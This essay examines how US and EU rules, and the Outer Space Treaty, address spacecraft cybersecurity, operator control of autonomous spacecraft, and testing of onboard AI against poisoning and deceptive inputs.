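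In 2023 NASA published a much broader guide to space security, which covers what attackers can do and how to counter them, but projects do not have to follow it. Officials said a guide was the quickest way to share the advice because formal requirements take a long time to adopt. They were also cautious about new requirements because they cannot physically reach a spacecraft to repair it after launch.

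That caution is reasonable, but the lack of access is also a reason to decide on protections early, because engineers have to install any hardware the protections need before launch. NASA was more prescriptive about ordinary computer systems, including those on the ground. In 2022 it issued seven handbooks of security procedures for them, but it doesn't consider spacecraft or their onboard computers subject to those rules.

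GAO recommended that NASA make a plan, with dates, for adding essential protections to its mandatory policies and standards. NASA agreed to keep improving the policies but refused to set dates. MeriTalk reported that NASA's chief information officer, Jeffrey Seaton, wrote that it was "not feasible to develop one set of essential controls" for every type of spacecraft. GAO replied that it had not asked for a single set, and that NASA could add the protections to its standards and let each project select those it needed.

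NASA also pointed to its existing schedule for reviewing standards, which the auditors thought too passive when threats change so quickly. The auditors have the stronger case, because Seaton objects to a uniform list, which a timetable doesn't require, and without dates nobody can tell whether NASA is late. The recommendation remains "Open" on GAO's website, and in January GAO (2026) still counted it among 30 unfinished recommendations for NASA's chief information officer.

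### A bill to make NASA set dates

Two members of the House of Representatives, Maxwell Frost and Don Beyer, tried to settle the argument with the *Spacecraft Cybersecurity Act* (2024). The bill would have given NASA 270 days to complete a plan for updating its policies, with milestone dates, a schedule for later reviews and an estimate of the resources needed. Lemac-Vincere, a specialist in space and cybersecurity at the University of Strathclyde, wrote in *NASA science mission spacecraft are at risk from hackers* (2024) that NASA would have to update its policies within the 270 days. But the deadline applied only to the plan, and NASA would have chosen the dates for the updates itself. The bill would not have required recoverable control, repairable software or tests of onboard AI.

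Frost also proposed an amendment with the same purpose to a larger NASA bill but withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee. CongressDocket's *Spacecraft Cybersecurity Act* (2024) lists no action on the separate bill after Frost introduced it on 9 July 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The *NASA Reauthorization Act of 2026*, a new bill, could have revived the idea, but its table of contents had no section on cybersecurity when its sponsors introduced it on 30 January. The House committee approved it unanimously five days later, after considering more than three dozen amendments and adopting nearly all of them, according to *House Committee Approves New NASA Authorization Bill* (2026). The approved version therefore differs from the original.

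The similarly named Satellite Cybersecurity Act is a bill that concerns commercial companies. The Record's *Senators return to effort to boost cybersecurity for commercial satellite industry* reports that it would have the Commerce Department write voluntary guidelines. A Senate committee voted for an amended version on 14 April 2026, according to WTFVote's *Satellite Cybersecurity Act of 2025*.

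### What Directive 5 means by control

Space Policy Directive 5, which President Trump issued in September 2020, comes closest to a general American rule on regaining control of spacecraft. It states that operators should have cybersecurity plans that enable them, or automated systems in their control centres, to "retain or recover positive control" of their spacecraft. It also states that engineers should design spacecraft before launch so that operators can update the software remotely.

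The directive defines *positive control* narrowly, as assurance that a spacecraft will carry out only commands from an authorised source, in the right order and at the right time. This covers an intruder who sends unauthorised telecommands, but it fits an evasion attack badly because the attacker sends no command. An operator could have positive control in this sense and still lose a docking spacecraft because of a false image. Another part of the directive recommends protection against spoofing but gives no test for a learned model.

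The directive instructs government agencies and sets no penalties for private operators. GAO describes one of the directive's principles as requiring developers to prevent unauthorised access to critical functions, but the text says only that owners and operators should consider such protection in light of their risks. This advice becomes an obligation when an agency writes it into a regulation, licence or contract, which is why the dispute over NASA's purchasing rules matters.

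### The proposed EU Space Act and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national rules with common ones on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact. It would bind operators based in the EU and foreign operators that provide space services or data there. Spacecraft used only for defence or national security would be exempt.

Operators would have to assess security risks from a mission's design to its disposal, and manage them on the ground as well as in orbit. Their duties would include controlling access, using encryption, monitoring for intrusions, testing their defences, keeping backups, planning how to continue and recover after an incident, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Small companies and research institutions would have lighter duties.

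A recovery plan may not ensure that people can regain control of a compromised satellite. An operator might plan to restore service by moving customers to another satellite while the compromised one stays out of control. That would satisfy the customers but not the owners of nearby satellites, so a rule about control needs to cover the spacecraft as well as the service.

The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and member state governments agree on a text, and both were still working on it at the end of 2025. The Commission wants the rules to apply to spacecraft launched from January 2030, so no operator has to comply with them in late 2026. NIS2, an EU directive on network security, already covers some operators of ground infrastructure for space services, but it does not set design standards for spacecraft.

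The Space Act proposal has no separate rules for onboard AI, so a learned navigation model would come under the general duties to assess risks and test defences. A conscientious operator would include data poisoning and evasion attacks, but another might test only the network and the radio link.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is much more specific about attacks. Makers of high-risk AI systems must take suitable measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. People must also be able to oversee such a system and intervene in its operation or stop it. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention spacecraft. The nearest entry covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which might include a model that helps run a satellite internet network. AI made solely for military use or scientific research is exempt, so the Act probably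 doesn't cover the software on a science probe.

Even where the AI Act applied, the way it provides for stopping a system would need adapting for spacecraft. A stop command from the ground may arrive too late, so the operator would need a tested onboard rule for reaching a safe state.

### "Continuing supervision"

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies more widely than the other rules, because all the major spacefaring countries have joined it. Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate country to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. Governments usually pass this duty on to companies through licences. They are directly responsible for the spacecraft of their own agencies, such as NASA.

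The treaty doesn't define continuing supervision, and autonomy makes that omission more important. On a strict reading, a government can't supervise an activity unless someone under its authority can monitor it and step in. A spacecraft that makes dangerous decisions while nobody can correct it would be hard to reconcile with Article VI. Supporters of this reading can point to the word "continuing", which would add nothing if a licence before launch were enough. They can also cite Article VIII, under which the country that registers a spacecraft keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it.

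On a looser reading, the government supervises the company and its activity as a whole and does not have to follow each decision made on board. It can approve the design, demand reports, inspect records and withdraw the licence. Starlink fits this reading because SpaceX reports its satellites' automatic manoeuvres to the US regulator only after they happen. "Jurisdiction and control" can likewise mean legal authority over the spacecraft rather than a working radio link.

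The looser reading is more convincing about individual decisions. Satellites were out of contact for long periods when governments negotiated the treaty, so a duty to watch constantly would have made many ordinary missions unlawful. But a government needs a way to make its supervision effective. If a regulator learns that an onboard model is unsafe and the company can't change it or switch it off, withdrawing the licence won't alter what the satellite does.

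A reasonable middle position is that the company must be able to explain the limits on its software, report when the software exceeds them, and restrict it at the next opportunity. A company operating an autonomous spacecraft could meet this standard unless an intruder had permanently locked it out of the spacecraft. Even then, the government might have met its own duty if it had insisted on sound precautions. Article VI sets no technical threshold, so countries can license very different degrees of autonomy.

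### Do spacecraft differ too much for common rules?

*Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?*, a paper by Thummala, Rice and Falco for the February 2026 SpaceSec workshop, supports Seaton's objection to a single set of controls. They argue that spacecraft vary far more than industrial equipment on Earth. Power or water companies often use the same types of controllers, so a secure configuration for one plant can work at many others with few changes. A spacecraft's design, by contrast, depends on its orbit, lifetime, radiation exposure, power supply and budget.

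How telecommands are protected, for example, depends on the mission. A small satellite on a short mission may use a secret key that engineers install before launch and never change. A navigation satellite with a fifteen-year mission may need several authorised ground stations, a hierarchy of keys and regular key replacement. A relay near the Moon may have to decide for itself whether to trust a sender. Thummala and colleagues regard these as incompatible designs rather than different settings of one design.

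A common deadline for software repairs would cause similar trouble. In their example, a small satellite receives 9,600 bits per second during ten minutes of contact a day, which gives it

9,600 × 600 ÷ 8 = 720,000 bytes a day.

If this satellite's complete software were 30 megabytes, sending it would take about 42 days even if the operator sent nothing else. The operator therefore could not meet a rule requiring every operator to be able to replace all of a satellite's software within 30 days, although the rule would be easy to meet for many larger satellites.

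These examples are a strong argument against prescribing one design or one number, but common rules are still possible if they specify the outcome and let engineers choose the design. Thummala and colleagues themselves recommend security profiles for different missions, and objectives tied to keeping the mission going, instead of uniform checklists. For the small satellite, the rule could require its operator to be able to disable or replace any software that could cause irreversible harm. A small patch or a switch back to simpler software might be enough.

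Naming the intended outcome can also reveal gaps in a design rule. For example, a rule to reject every command that fails the cryptographic check could lock out the spacecraft's own operator, because radiation can change one bit of a stored key and make valid commands fail. The rule should therefore require both that outsiders can't command the spacecraft and that the operator can regain access if a key fails. A mission could meet the second requirement by carrying a protected backup key, or by keeping several copies of the key and repairing any that are damaged.

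For onboard AI, the required outcome could be that no single false input makes the spacecraft exceed its safety limits. A docking spacecraft might meet this requirement by using two independent distance sensors, and a rover might meet it by stopping. The operator of either would have to show this in simulations that include attacks the developers had not seen in advance.

Outcome rules are harder to check than design rules, though. An inspector can quickly check whether a satellite uses a certain type of encryption, but needs expertise and access to judge whether an operator could recover control. If the required outcome is vague, a company can also decide for itself what counts as meeting it. A regulator would have to specify what counts as evidence, such as a recovery exercise on a ground copy of the satellite. Some design rules will probably remain useful as a minimum, especially for the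 few protections that nearly every spacecraft needs.

### Who pays

Industry's main objection is cost. Thummala and colleagues draw on a January 2025 White House report for which officials collected the views of space companies. Smaller firms saw security as competing with the mission for money and staff, and their first concern was convincing investors that the product would work. Development teams complained that security requirements slowed innovation. Companies also wanted new rules to apply to future spacecraft rather than existing ones, which is fair where compliance would require hardware that operators cannot install in orbit.

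The paper adds that a radiation-hardened processor with formal security certification may cost 100 times as much as a commercial one. That figure is a poor estimate of the price of security because it also includes protection against radiation. Writing a recovery plan, separating the payload from the controls or testing new settings on a simulator costs far less, but each takes staff time that a small team may not have.

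Lemac-Vincere suggests financial incentives, technical help and a gradual introduction of rules for smaller contractors. This support seems better than a blanket exemption, because a small company's satellite can still hit someone else's. The company wouldn't bear the whole cost of the debris, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing a collision.

A company's size is also a poor guide to how much testing its AI needs. A start-up whose model sorts photographs on a satellite that has no engine could reasonably do only a few basic checks. If the same start-up let a model steer a spacecraft towards another company's satellite, it should have to test that model against deliberate deception, however small its budget.
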